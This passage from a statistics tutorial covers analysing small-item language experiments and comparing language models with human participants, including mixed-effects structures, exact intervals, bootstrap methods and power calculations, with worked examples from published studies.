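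Separation is easy to spot in a table that counts right and wrong answers in each condition, because one cell contains a zero. *Spatial communication systems across languages reflect universal action constraints* warns that researchers who overlook it can report relative risks in the hundreds of thousands. Separation also occurs in experiments with people. In *The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers' referential expressions*, speakers never repeated a noun phrase in one condition, so the researchers switched to a Bayesian regression for that outcome.

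Another option is Firth's method, which slightly penalizes extreme estimates. In a comparison of two conditions, it amounts to adding half a right answer and half a wrong answer to each condition. The counts in the example become 12.5 to 0.5 against 6.5 to 6.5, and the estimated difference is 3.2 log-odds instead of infinity. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* used this method because participants made a median of only three errors. But the standard version has no random effects, so it treats every answer as independent.

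If each item has one answer per condition, an exact paired test avoids the infinite estimate. It uses only the items whose result changed between conditions. In the example, six items changed, all in the same direction. If both directions were equally likely, this would happen with probability 2 × 0.5⁶ = .03. If the language model's probabilities are available, the best solution is to analyse the surprisal differences, because these still vary between items when all 12 answers are correct.

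### Small-sample corrections and their limits

Even with the right random effects, the large-sample threshold of 1.96 is too lenient for a small set. For a t-test on item averages, it gives a Type I error rate of 6% with 24 items, 8% with 12 and 11% with six. Barr and colleagues' simulations of the maximal structure gave similar rates, 6.3% with 24 items and 7.2% with 12. The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods correct this, but they do not fix a singular fit. If the software has estimated the variation between items as zero, the degrees of freedom will also be too high.

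Resampling whole items, known as a cluster bootstrap, does not assume that item effects are normally distributed. The researcher draws 12 items at random from the set of 12, allowing repeats, and keeps all the scores for each drawn item together. The researcher then calculates the average effect, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Drawing single scores instead of items would again be pseudoreplication.

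With few items, the simple bootstrap interval is too narrow. For the 12 sentences that averaged 1.5 bits, it runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 bits, while the t-test interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9. If item effects are normally distributed, the bootstrap interval misses the true average about 9% of the time with 12 items and 13% with six, instead of the intended 5%.

A related method, the sign-flip test, reverses the sign of each item's difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. It keeps its error rate at 5% or below if positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely when there is no effect. Five items have only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or .0625, which is above the 5% threshold.

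In Bayesian regression, the researcher specifies a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the scores, and the software combines it with the data. A suitable prior keeps the estimated spread away from zero and the log-odds away from infinity. In *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference*, a study of sentence comprehension, the researchers expected very high accuracy in the baseline condition. Their prior for its log-odds had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3, which corresponds to a typical accuracy of 92%, with about two-thirds of the probability between 38% and 99.6%. With this prior, they could keep all the random effects.

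In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for such analyses of AI evaluations. They recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where partial pooling lets related tasks inform each other. Agents often pass every attempt at a task or fail every one, and for such data the paper uses a beta-binomial distribution, which allows success rates to differ more between tasks.

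The evidence for the smallest sets is limited. The example with little data has only 10 repeats per task, but it covers 165 tasks and 11,650 observations. Another example estimates the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, from 1,257 and 6,768 answers. These scores differ by about 1.8 log-odds, while the prior for the spread between such domains has a scale of 0.1, but there are enough answers for the data to easily outweigh the prior. With 20 answers in each domain, the same prior would pull both estimates most of the way to their common average.

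Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by noting that their prior is explicit, so others can criticise it. That is an advantage over a hidden assumption that the items don't vary. With a dozen items, however, the researcher should repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

### A study that ended with intercepts only

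Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) followed the maximal rule in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* and still ended with random intercepts alone. They looked inside four language models for the part of the internal signal that controls a grammatical choice, such as a singular or plural verb, and tested whether a change learned in one language had the same effect in another. The sentences came from templates, and the units in the regression are languages and language models instead of items, but the statistics are the same.

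The regression predicts the strength of the transfer from the syntactic distance between the two languages, the size of the language model and the interaction of the two. Boguraev and colleagues began with the maximal structure and removed slopes that overlapped with other terms until the fit converged. No slopes were left:

`max_odds ~ typological_distance * model_size + (1 | train_lang) + (1 | eval_lang) + (1 | model)`

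This formula assumes that distance has the same effect in every language and every language model. The number-agreement data contain more than 500 scores, but they come from 12 languages and four language models, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

The main finding is that transfer is weaker between more distant languages. The coefficient was negative at all nine sentence positions tested, across three constructions, with p below .001 each time. This consistency makes the direction of the effect credible for these languages, even if the p-values themselves are not credible.

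The evidence that distance matters more in larger language models is much weaker, since this effect was significant at only three of the nine positions. Size differs only between language models, so Barr's rule calls for a random slope for distance by language model. In effect, the researchers are fitting a line through four points, each the distance slope for one language model. That leaves two degrees of freedom and a significance threshold of 4.3 for t. Readers would learn more from seeing the four slopes separately than from the p-value.

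Boguraev and colleagues did report the starting structure, the simplification and the final formula, so readers can see which assumption the result depends on.

### How to choose

A researcher with few items can settle most of the analysis before seeing any scores:

1. If only language models are under test, average the repeated runs for each item and condition. Calculate the effect for each item, whether a difference or a difference of differences, and run a t-test on those values. To compare two language models, first subtract one's effect from the other's for each item.
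2. If several items share a verb or a template, average over the items that share it and count verbs or templates as the units.
3. If the scores are right or wrong, use surprisal differences instead where possible. Otherwise count the answers in each condition, and if a cell contains zero, use an exact paired test or a Bayesian regression.
4. If people took part as well, start with the maximal structure for the effect under test. Test the effect by comparing two regressions that differ only in that fixed effect, and keep its random slopes in both.
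5. If that fit fails or is singular, remove the correlations first, then random effects for factors that are not under test. If the slope for the effect under test still has an estimated spread of zero, don't take this as proof that the items are alike. Use min F′, which never exceeded the 5% error rate in the simulations by Barr and colleagues, and accept the loss of power.
6. If there are only four or five units of some kind, such as language models, report each one separately and limit the claim to those units.
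7. Report the formula, every term removed and the reason. State in words what the removal assumes, for example that the effect is the same size for every item.

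## How should a language model be compared with human participants?

Suppose forty people and one language model judge the same twelve sentences, and the researcher queries the model forty times to match the number of people. The people average 80% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error is 10/√40 = 1.6 points. This estimates how much the average would typically vary across groups of forty people.

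Over forty runs, the language model averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and a standard error of 0.8 points. The standard error only estimates how much the average would change in another forty runs of the same program at the same settings. If the researcher switched off random sampling, all the runs would be identical and the standard error would be zero, even though a different language model might score 50% or 95%.

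*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes language models as neither individual participants, whose repeated answers a researcher could simply average, nor populations of independently varying people. It gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants. This pseudoreplication makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to decide before the study which unit they are sampling. The unit is the model in a comparison of many models, and the separate session in a test of how reliably one model answers.

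Researchers have four main ways to set up the comparison, and each supports a different claim.

### Why the comparison needs an item slope

People and the language model usually judge the same sentences. The factor "agent" (person or language model) therefore varies within items, and the regression needs a random slope for it. The slope allows one sentence to be hard for the language model and easy for people, and another to be the reverse. For a set of minimal pairs, the full formula is:

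`correct ~ agent * condition + (condition | participant) + (agent * condition | item)`

Participants have no random slope for agent, because each participant is either a human or a language model. If each item appears in only one condition, the item term reduces to `(agent | item)`.

Without the slope, a regression can show a difference between people and the language model that is due only to which sentences happened to be chosen. Collecting more answers makes this worse, as extra readers did in the example with nouns and verbs. Suppose that people and the model are each right 80% of the time on average, but that the gap between them varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 30 points. With ten sentences and 400 answers from each group, a regression without the slope will show a false difference in more than half of such studies.

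With only a dozen items, a researcher comparing one language model with people can instead calculate each item's effect twice, once from the language model and once from the participants' average, and run a t-test on the differences. This ignores the variation that comes from which people were sampled, which matters little if many took part.

### Each language model as one participant

In the first design, the researcher treats each language model as a participant, like each person, and fits the formula above. This supports a claim about language models in general. It assumes that the tested language models are independent draws from a population, although many share training data or a developer. It also assumes that language models differ from each other as much as people do, because the regression estimates one spread for all participants.

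*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare 25 language models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. It tested two kinds of "if" sentence. People usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that there is no money unless the lawn gets mown. But "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", known as a biscuit conditional, suggests that the pizza is there whether or not you're hungry.

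Each prompt described a situation, quoted such a sentence and asked whether its second half was true. In the critical prompts the "if" part was false: the lawn had not been mown, or John was not hungry. The expected answer was "no" for the standard type and "yes" for the biscuit type. Each language had 54 test prompts, including only nine critical ones for each type. Each person answered 18 of the 54, while each language model answered all 54 in all four languages. That makes about 5,600 answers from 313 people and 5,400 from only 25 language models.

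The baseline regression had only random intercepts:

`accuracy ~ 1 + (1 | participant) + (1 | item)`

Removing the participant intercept worsened the fit by a χ² of 1264, and removing the item intercept worsened it by 2144. The threshold for significance was 3.84, so both participants and items clearly differed in overall level. These tests do not show whether random slopes are needed.

In the control prompts, where the "if" part was true, people and language models did not differ significantly (p = .54). In the critical prompts the gap was large. Converted to probabilities, the final regression gives these accuracies for a typical participant and a typical critical prompt:

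| | Standard | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 93% | 59% |
| Language model | 40% | 6% |

The interaction behind this gap is −3.19 log-odds, with a z of −25.75. That z is too large because the formulas Morosi and colleagues give for the human comparison have no random slopes. When they analysed the language models alone, letting the contrast between the two sentence types vary between language models improved the fit (χ² = 106). The effect of critical prompts probably varies a lot between language models too. With 25 language models, the interaction would stay significant unless its standard deviation between them exceeded about 3.19 × √25/2.06 = 7.7 log-odds. That is implausibly large, since accuracies from 2% to 98% span only about 8 log-odds, so the direction of the result is still credible.

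Few of the language models in the table score near the average, however. Twelve of the 25 followed the logical definition of "if" and so gave neither expected answer. Eight treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer for standard conditionals but the wrong one for biscuit conditionals. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 97% on standard conditionals and 17% on biscuit conditionals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11% and 3%. A plot of each model's scores is therefore more informative than the mean.

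Higher accuracy can also make a language model less like people. People gave the expected biscuit answer only 57% of the time, so a model that always gave it would score better than they did. All 25 language models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced many of them.

The design doesn't work with only a few language models. Lin suggests using about 20 for a stable estimate of how much models vary, and advises treating results from fewer than five as a description of those particular models.

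### Each sampled answer as a participant

In the second design, the researcher tests a single language model many times and treats each run, a fresh conversation, as a participant:

`score ~ condition + (condition | run) + (condition | item)`

The answers are separate draws from what this program would say, so the analysis can show that the program has an effect with these settings and this prompt. Comparing it with a sample of people can show that it differs from people. Neither result extends to other language models. Lin gives sample code for this design with random intercepts for session and item, and recommends adding random slopes when the condition varies within sessions or items.

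Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, ran twelve preregistered experiments on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller open model. They used 16 to 54 target items per experiment and presented each item 1,000 times. ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven.

In one experiment, language models had to decide whether an invented word such as "maluma" or "takete" named a round or a spiky shape. ChatGPT chose "round" 79% of the time for the ten round-sounding words and 49% of the time for the ten spiky-sounding ones, an effect of 2.02 log-odds with a standard error of 0.34. If the 20,000 answers had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.03. The mixed-effects model correctly gave a larger one because it accounted for differences between the 20 words.

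Another experiment shows how the same method can fail. Cai and colleagues asked trivia questions with a wrong word in them, such as one that calls Snoopy a cat instead of a dog. ChatGPT reported errors in 13% of these questions and in almost none of the correct ones. The regression gave this difference a standard error of 0.00 and a z of 122,035, which 54 sentences cannot justify. Such values suggest that the fit failed, probably because the rate in one condition was near zero. ChatGPT was counted as matching the human pattern because it reported errors less often for a similar wrong word ("cat", 13%) than for a less similar one ("mouse", 17%), but with p = .036 this is weak support for one of the ten successes.

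The count of successes also gives small and large effects equal weight. Depending on the verb, ChatGPT's pronouns referred to the object of the sentence 95% or 0% of the time. It used American words 93% of the time when told that its conversation partner was American, and 91% when told that the partner was British. Both results count as matches with people.

The score of ten against seven also does not show that ChatGPT is generally more human-like. The verdicts for the two language models differed in only three experiments, all in ChatGPT's favour. If each model were equally likely to be favoured in each of those experiments, all three would favour the same model 25% of the time.

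A claim that a language model differs from people needs a test of the interaction between the experimental condition and the type of participant (model or human). A significant effect in people and a non-significant one in the model is not enough. Most of Cai and colleagues' experiments had no human data of their own, so they compared the results with the pattern in published studies. One experiment that did have human data shows why this is risky. People prefer a short word ("math" over "mathematics") when the sentence makes the meaning predictable. ChatGPT chose the short word in 26% of predictable sentences and 20% of neutral ones, a non-significant difference (p = .10), so the experiment counted as a failure. But when they put the human answers into the same regression, ChatGPT's effect did not differ significantly from people's (p = .34), although Vicuna's did (p = .006).

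### Comparing scores item by item

Two groups can have the same average score but find different sentences difficult. In the third design, the researcher therefore compares the language model's score on each item with the average human response to that item. Each item counts as one observation, so the result can generalize to similar sentences, but only for the language model tested.

The human averages contain noise because only a limited number of people judged each item. Their reliability is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items. This is the same ratio as the shrinkage factor k in partial pooling.

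A measure's correlation with a perfectly measured score cannot on average exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. As *From Prompts to Constructs* notes, a reliability of 0.40 limits this correlation to about 0.63, however strong the real relationship is.

Suppose people accept the average sentence 50% of the time, and the true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across sentences (a variance of 0.04). With ten judgments per sentence, the noise variance is about 0.021, so the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.021) = 0.66, and the limit on the correlation is its square root, 0.81. With forty judgments, the limit rises to 0.94. If a language model's scores correlate at 0.60 with averages from ten people, the estimated correlation without the noise is 0.60/0.81 = 0.74. If the language model's scores come from sampled answers, they need the same correction.

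A regression on the single human responses avoids the separate correction:

`human_response ~ surprisal + (surprisal | participant) + (1 | item)`

The item intercepts measure the differences between items that surprisal leaves unexplained. If adding surprisal reduces their standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.8, their variance falls from 1.0 to 0.64, so surprisal explains 36% of the original variance.

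For the invented words, Cai and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers correlated with human answers at 0.85 and Vicuna's at 0.18. Only 18 words had human data, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 0.64 to 0.94 for ChatGPT and −0.31 to 0.60 for Vicuna. The correlations also pool round-sounding and spiky-sounding words, so a language model could get a high value by separating the two groups, even if it could not tell which words within each group sound roundest.

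Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that averages over conditions can hide differences between language models. They used garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. Many people answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?", though this does not follow from the sentence. The 69 sentence sets gave 456 sentence-question pairs. Ten people answered each pair, and each person saw only one pair, which prevents fatigue and learning from earlier pairs.

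When Amouyal and colleagues ranked the six conditions by average accuracy, all the language models produced an order close to the human one, and size made little difference. When they ranked individual items, larger models matched people better. The first comparison has only six data points, so it could hardly have separated the models. The second is very noisy, with ten answers per item, but that noise lowers the correlation for all the models and does not by itself favour the larger ones.

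The most precise human data of this kind come from the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark, which Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. They recorded how long 2,000 people took to read each word of sentences from seven constructions. One sentence was "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", where readers slow down at "conducted". The matched version removes the ambiguity by replacing "warned" with "who were warned". Each of the three garden-path constructions had 24 item sets.

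With 8,000 observations per condition, about 330 people read each version of each item. If single reading times have a standard deviation of 300 ms, the slowdown for one item has a standard error of about 23 ms. With 20 readers per version, the standard error would be 95 ms, which could hide most differences between items.

To turn surprisal into reading times, Huang and colleagues first measured how the two are related in ordinary filler sentences. In its simplest form the prediction for a garden-path item is:

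predicted slowdown = (ms per bit in the fillers) × (surprisal in the ambiguous version − surprisal in the matched version)

If readers took 3 ms longer per bit of surprisal and the versions of a sentence differed by 5 bits, the predicted slowdown would be 15 ms. Predictions made this way from a recurrent network and a transformer were far smaller than the slowdowns readers showed, and failed to predict which constructions were harder than others. Surprisal only partly explained the differences between items in the same construction.

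This is strong evidence that surprisal from these two language models does not account for the difficulty, because noise in the human data is too small to explain the gap. However, the calculation assumes that the relationship in simple filler sentences also holds for much more surprising words. Comparing only the direction of the effect would have suggested a success, since surprisal does rise at "conducted".

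### Placing a language model among individual people

The fourth design treats the language model as a single case and asks how unusual it would be as a person. The researcher calculates the same score for everyone, such as accuracy or the size of an effect, and compares the language model with the whole spread:

t = (language model's score − human average) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here s is the standard deviation between the n people, and t has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first design also reduces to this when it includes only one language model.

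In the opening example, the language model scored 70% and the forty people averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap is more than six times the standard error of the human average, so the language model clearly scores below the average person on these sentences. But it is still well within the range of individual people, since t is only −0.99 and about one person in six would score below 70%.

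This design assumes that the spread reflects real differences between people, but with twelve sentences it may not. If every person had exactly an 80% chance of answering each sentence correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The spread of 10 points in the example could therefore be due to chance alone, and almost any language model will fall within the human range if the test is short enough. An average over forty runs also contains much less noise than one person's single attempt, so the two are not directly comparable.

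Comparisons between people and language models are fairer when both get the same number of trials. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026), both answered 42 items three times each, for 126 trials per language. Each participant's stability score for an item was 1 if the three answers were all correct or all incorrect, and 0 otherwise.

The data on conditionals would be hard to analyse in this way because each person saw only three critical prompts of each type. Individual scores could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to show whether some people read every "if" as "only if", as eight of the language models did.

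### The dispute over 80 sentences

The choice of design and scoring method can reverse a conclusion even when the sentences stay the same. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The test covered eight phenomena, including plural agreement, adverb order and centre embedding (clauses nested inside each other), with only ten sentences for each, five grammatical and five not.

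Every system answered each sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 answers. Eighty people also took part, ten for each phenomenon. Each person judged only one phenomenon and saw each of its sentences ten times.

Dentella and colleagues compared three language models with people on judging whether sentences were grammatical. The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" in 75% of cases, although only half the sentences were grammatical. The difference between a model's acceptance rates for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences measures its ability to tell them apart separately from its bias towards "yes". Because the two halves are equal in size, this difference is twice the distance of the model's accuracy from 50%. It was 18, 11 and 14 points for the three models, so they barely distinguished the sentences, and the bias is not the whole problem. People did much better on the ungrammatical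 sentences and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these systems could not serve as models of human language ability.

The comparison with people is less certain than the statistics imply. The difference between people and language models on grammatical sentences had a standard error of about 1.0 log-odds. The extra difference on ungrammatical sentences had a standard error of about 0.13, with a z of 15.46. Both estimates come from the same three language models and 80 sentences, so the second standard error being about an eighth of the first suggests that the regression had no random slopes for condition.

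Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, instead wrote a matched counterpart for each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two versions. On this measure, the GPT-3 systems gave the grammatical version the higher probability almost every time, except in centre embedding, where people were also below chance, at 47%. The surprisal difference between the versions also predicted how often people accepted the sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67. Here too, part of the correlation comes from the overall difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each phenomenon still had about ten items, and a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

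Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks some sentences as ungrammatical because they use "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers accept. A plot of individual participants shows two groups for these sentences, one that followed the key and one that accepted everything. People also accepted adverb orders like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time. The people who accepted these sentences may speak a different variety of English. This is an example of the fourth design, but with ten people per phenomenon it shows only that such groups exist, not how common they are.

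Finally, they noted that people had pressed one of two keys while the language models had answered freely. When they gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 system. Both GPT-3 systems stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original answer key.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, raised three objections to the new analysis. First, fewer than half of its sentences came from the original set, and the human participants had judged single sentences, not pairs. If surprisal showed whether a sentence is grammatical, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the best threshold was right only 58% to 60% of the time. Second, there were no human data for the new task. Third, the coding of the prompted answers was too generous,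 counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct response because it ends in "C", the letter for "correct".

The threshold result is weak evidence about grammar because a single threshold doesn't account for differences in length and message, which minimal pairs control for. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" has six words, while one of the grammatical sentences, about an ancient manuscript that a grad student was studying, has 26.

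The objection about the task is stronger. The probabilities show that the GPT-3 systems distinguish the two versions of a sentence, but people had a different and perhaps harder task, so the result does not show that the systems and people perform equally well. A fair comparison would ask people to choose between the same pairs, as Marvin and Linzen did, or ask both to judge single sentences in the same format. The rerun with the human instructions took the second approach, so it bears most directly on the original claim. The coding of the answers matters there, because four per cent of the GPT-3 answers fitted neither category.

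In a follow-up, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) defended prompting. They argued that researchers cannot read probabilities from people's neurons, so a method that works only on machines is an odd way to show that machines are human-like. They tested ChatGPT-4 on 40 sentences covering four of the eight phenomena and compared it with the earlier human data. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. It did better than people on grammatical sentences (93.5% correct) and worse on ungrammatical ones, and it changed its answer slightly more often (12.5% of the time, against 9.6%). The original sentences were already public when it was tested, so it may have seen them in training.

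The regression was:

`accuracy ~ type * condition + (1 | phenomenon/sentence)`

Here "type" means person or language model. The formula has no term for participants, so it treats the ten answers that a person gave to a sentence as independent. It also has no by-sentence slope for type, so it assumes that the gap between people and ChatGPT-4 is the same for every sentence in a condition. With this formula, the overall advantage of 4.2 points was highly significant (z = −3.77, p < .001). In a t-test on the gaps for the 40 sentences, it would be significant only if the standard deviation of the gaps within each condition were below about 13 points, which is unlikely when some sentences are much harder for one side than for the other.

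The paper's second analysis supports the same conclusion. When Dentella and colleagues kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, which removes the ten repeats, neither the overall difference (p = .069) nor the interaction with grammaticality (p = .161) was significant.

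## How many sentences and how many repeats are enough?

Dentella and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with people on 40 sentences, with ten repeated answers to each. Whether this is enough depends on how much the effect varies between items and between participants, and on how noisy a single answer is. With rough values for these three sources of variation, a researcher can estimate a study's precision before collecting data.

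### The precision of an estimated effect

Suppose that S participants each see all I items in both conditions. The variance of the estimated effect, which is its standard error squared, is:

variance = τ²/S + ω²/I + 2σ²/(S·I)

Here τ is the spread of the effect between participants, ω is its spread between items (the random slopes), and σ is the residual noise in one score. Each measured effect is the difference between two scores, so the random intercepts cancel and the noise variance counts twice.

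Take the reading experiment that Matuschek and colleagues simulated, with 50 participants, 20 items, a true effect of 25 ms and noise of 300 ms. Let the effect vary with a standard deviation of 80 ms between participants and also between items. The three terms are then 6,400/50 = 128, 6,400/20 = 320 and 180,000/1,000 = 180. They add up to 628, so the standard error is √628 = 25 ms, as large as the effect itself. Other numbers of participants and items give these results:

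| Participants | Items | Standard error (ms) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 25.1 | 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 19.9 | 24% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 17.9 | 29% |
| 50 | 81 | 15.9 | 35% |
| 50 | Unlimited | 11.3 | 60% |
| 174 | 174 | 8.9 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 81 | 8.9 | 80% |

With 20 items, adding participants cannot lower the standard error below √320 = 17.9 ms, because the second term does not depend on S. Power therefore cannot exceed about 29%, or 26% with the stricter threshold that 20 items require. Reaching 80% power takes about 81 items even with unlimited participants. With 50 participants, even unlimited items would give only 60% power.

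*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives formulas of this kind for many designs, along with an online power calculator. One of its graphs shows how power levels off as participants are added when each item belongs to only one condition. For a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation of the scores), with differences between items making up 30% of the total variance, power levels off at about 20% with eight items and 70% with 32. The calculator codes the conditions as −1 and +1, which halves the slopes, so the slope spread of 80 ms in the example above should be entered as 40 ms.

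The limit matters less when items hardly differ in their effects. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, analysed a study in which 1,020 people decided whether letter strings were words. People responded about 16 ms faster when a similar string flashed up just before the word. The effect had a spread of only 5.3 ms between people and 4.5 ms between words, while the residual noise was 149 ms. For such data the total number of responses matters most, and Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 per condition, for example 40 people each responding to 40 words.

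They also found that the calculator overestimated power for these data. When they drew random sets of 40 people and 40 words from the study, average power was 41%, while the formula for that design gives about 52%. A researcher who has data from a similar earlier study should therefore resample or simulate from it, and treat the formula as a quick first estimate.

*How Many Participants?*, a study based on large sets of human response times, found that for a fixed total number of trials, power was usually highest with many participants and few trials each. This seems to conflict with the table, but the same design is best under the formula when the effect varies much more between people than between items, because the best ratio of participants to items for a fixed number of trials is τ²/ω².

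### Repeated queries to one language model

When a researcher queries one language model R times per item, the runs take the place of the participants. The runs are draws from the same program, so they have no slopes of their own, and the variance is:

variance = ω²/I + 2σ²/(R·I)

More runs shrink only the noise term. Suppose that item effects have a standard deviation of 1 bit and that a single measurement of an item's effect has noise with a standard deviation of 2 bits, so that 2σ² = 4. A budget of 120 measurements can be spent in several ways:

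| Items | Runs per item | Standard error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.20 |

For a fixed number of queries, adding a new item always reduces the standard error more than adding another run. Twelve items with unlimited runs would still have a standard error of 0.29, larger than that of 30 items with four runs each.

Good items take time to write, while a query takes very little. If an item takes c times as long as a run, the best number of runs per item is √(c·2σ²/ω²). With the spreads above and an item that takes as long as 100 runs, the best number is √(100 × 4/1) = 20. When the scores are probabilities from a fixed language model, one run is enough.

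The number of items then depends on the size of the effect and the spread between items. For the twelve invented sentences, the spread was 2.22 bits. A t-test on the item differences needs these numbers of items for 80% power:

| True average effect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12 |
| 1.5 bits | 20 |
| 1 bit | 41 |
| 0.5 bits | 157 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The figures also depend on the estimated spread. Twelve items are compatible with a true spread anywhere from 1.6 to 3.8 bits, so detecting an effect of 1 bit could take as few as 22 items or as many as about 115. A pilot set of twelve sentences can show that a study needs dozens of items rather than hundreds, but it can't give the exact number. Simonsohn's five to ten carefully chosen stimuli have a different purpose, which is to check why an effect occurs.

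### When the answers are only right or wrong

If a language model gets all 12 items right, the usual standard error for an accuracy p on n items, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero. The 95% interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 12 sentences are enough to show that the model never fails.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, starts from a different question: how low could the true accuracy be before a perfect score became too unlikely? A language model with accuracy p gets 12 independent items right with probability p¹². This equals 2.5% when p is 0.735, so the 95% interval runs from 74% to 100%. The Wilson interval is an approximation that also stays between 0% and 100%:

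| Correct | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 10 of 12 | 62% to 104% | 55% to 95% | 52% to 98% |
| 9 of 12 | 51% to 99% | 47% to 91% | 43% to 95% |

Even with no errors, a model needs 72 different items for the lower limit of the exact 95% interval to reach 95%. Ten runs on the same 12 items could give 120 correct answers out of 120, and a researcher who counted them as independent would report a lower limit of 97%. For a claim about new sentences, the lower limit is still 74%, because only 12 items were tested.

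Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100% and measured each interval's coverage, or how often it contained the true value. The usual 95% interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, had a coverage of only 92.5% even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage, while the exact interval was somewhat wider than necessary.

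The usual confidence interval misses the true accuracy more often on easy grammar tests, where language models score close to 100%, than its average over all accuracies suggests. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, it gets every item right on a 12-item test 54% of the time. The interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true value, so its coverage is below 50%.

Comparing two language models by accuracy takes many more items. Suppose only the first model is right on 15% of items and only the second on 5%, a true difference of 10 points. A paired comparison needs about 150 items for 80% power. If the models still disagree on 20% of items but the true difference is only 5 points, it needs about 620.

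The sizes of surprisal differences can give stronger evidence than their directions alone with the same sentences. In the twelve-item example, the t-test on the sizes gave a p-value of .04, while counting only the directions gives .15.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found a similar advantage for probability over accuracy when they trained ten language models that differed only in their random starting values. On COPA, a test with 100 questions, accuracy averaged 78.8% with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. They divided each measure's average by its standard deviation across the ten training runs, which gave 39 for accuracy and 662 for the probability of the chosen answer. That comparison overstates the advantage of probability, because guessing already gives an average of about 0.5 on both measures. Subtracting 0.5 from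 each average first gives ratios of about 14 and 47, which is still a threefold advantage. These ratios reflect differences between training runs, and the advantage may not be the same for differences between items.

### What a significant result from a small study is worth

With 50 participants and 20 items, the reading experiment had a standard error of 25 ms. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 49 ms. The true effect is 25 ms, so every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 1.96. Larger studies reduce this overstatement.

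Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose that researchers calculate two quantities besides power. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, both depend only on the ratio of the true effect to the standard error. In the reading experiment they look like this:

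| True effect | Power | Wrong sign, if significant | Average exaggeration, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ms | 80% | almost never | 1.1 times |
| 25 ms | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 5 ms | 5% | 28% | 12 times |

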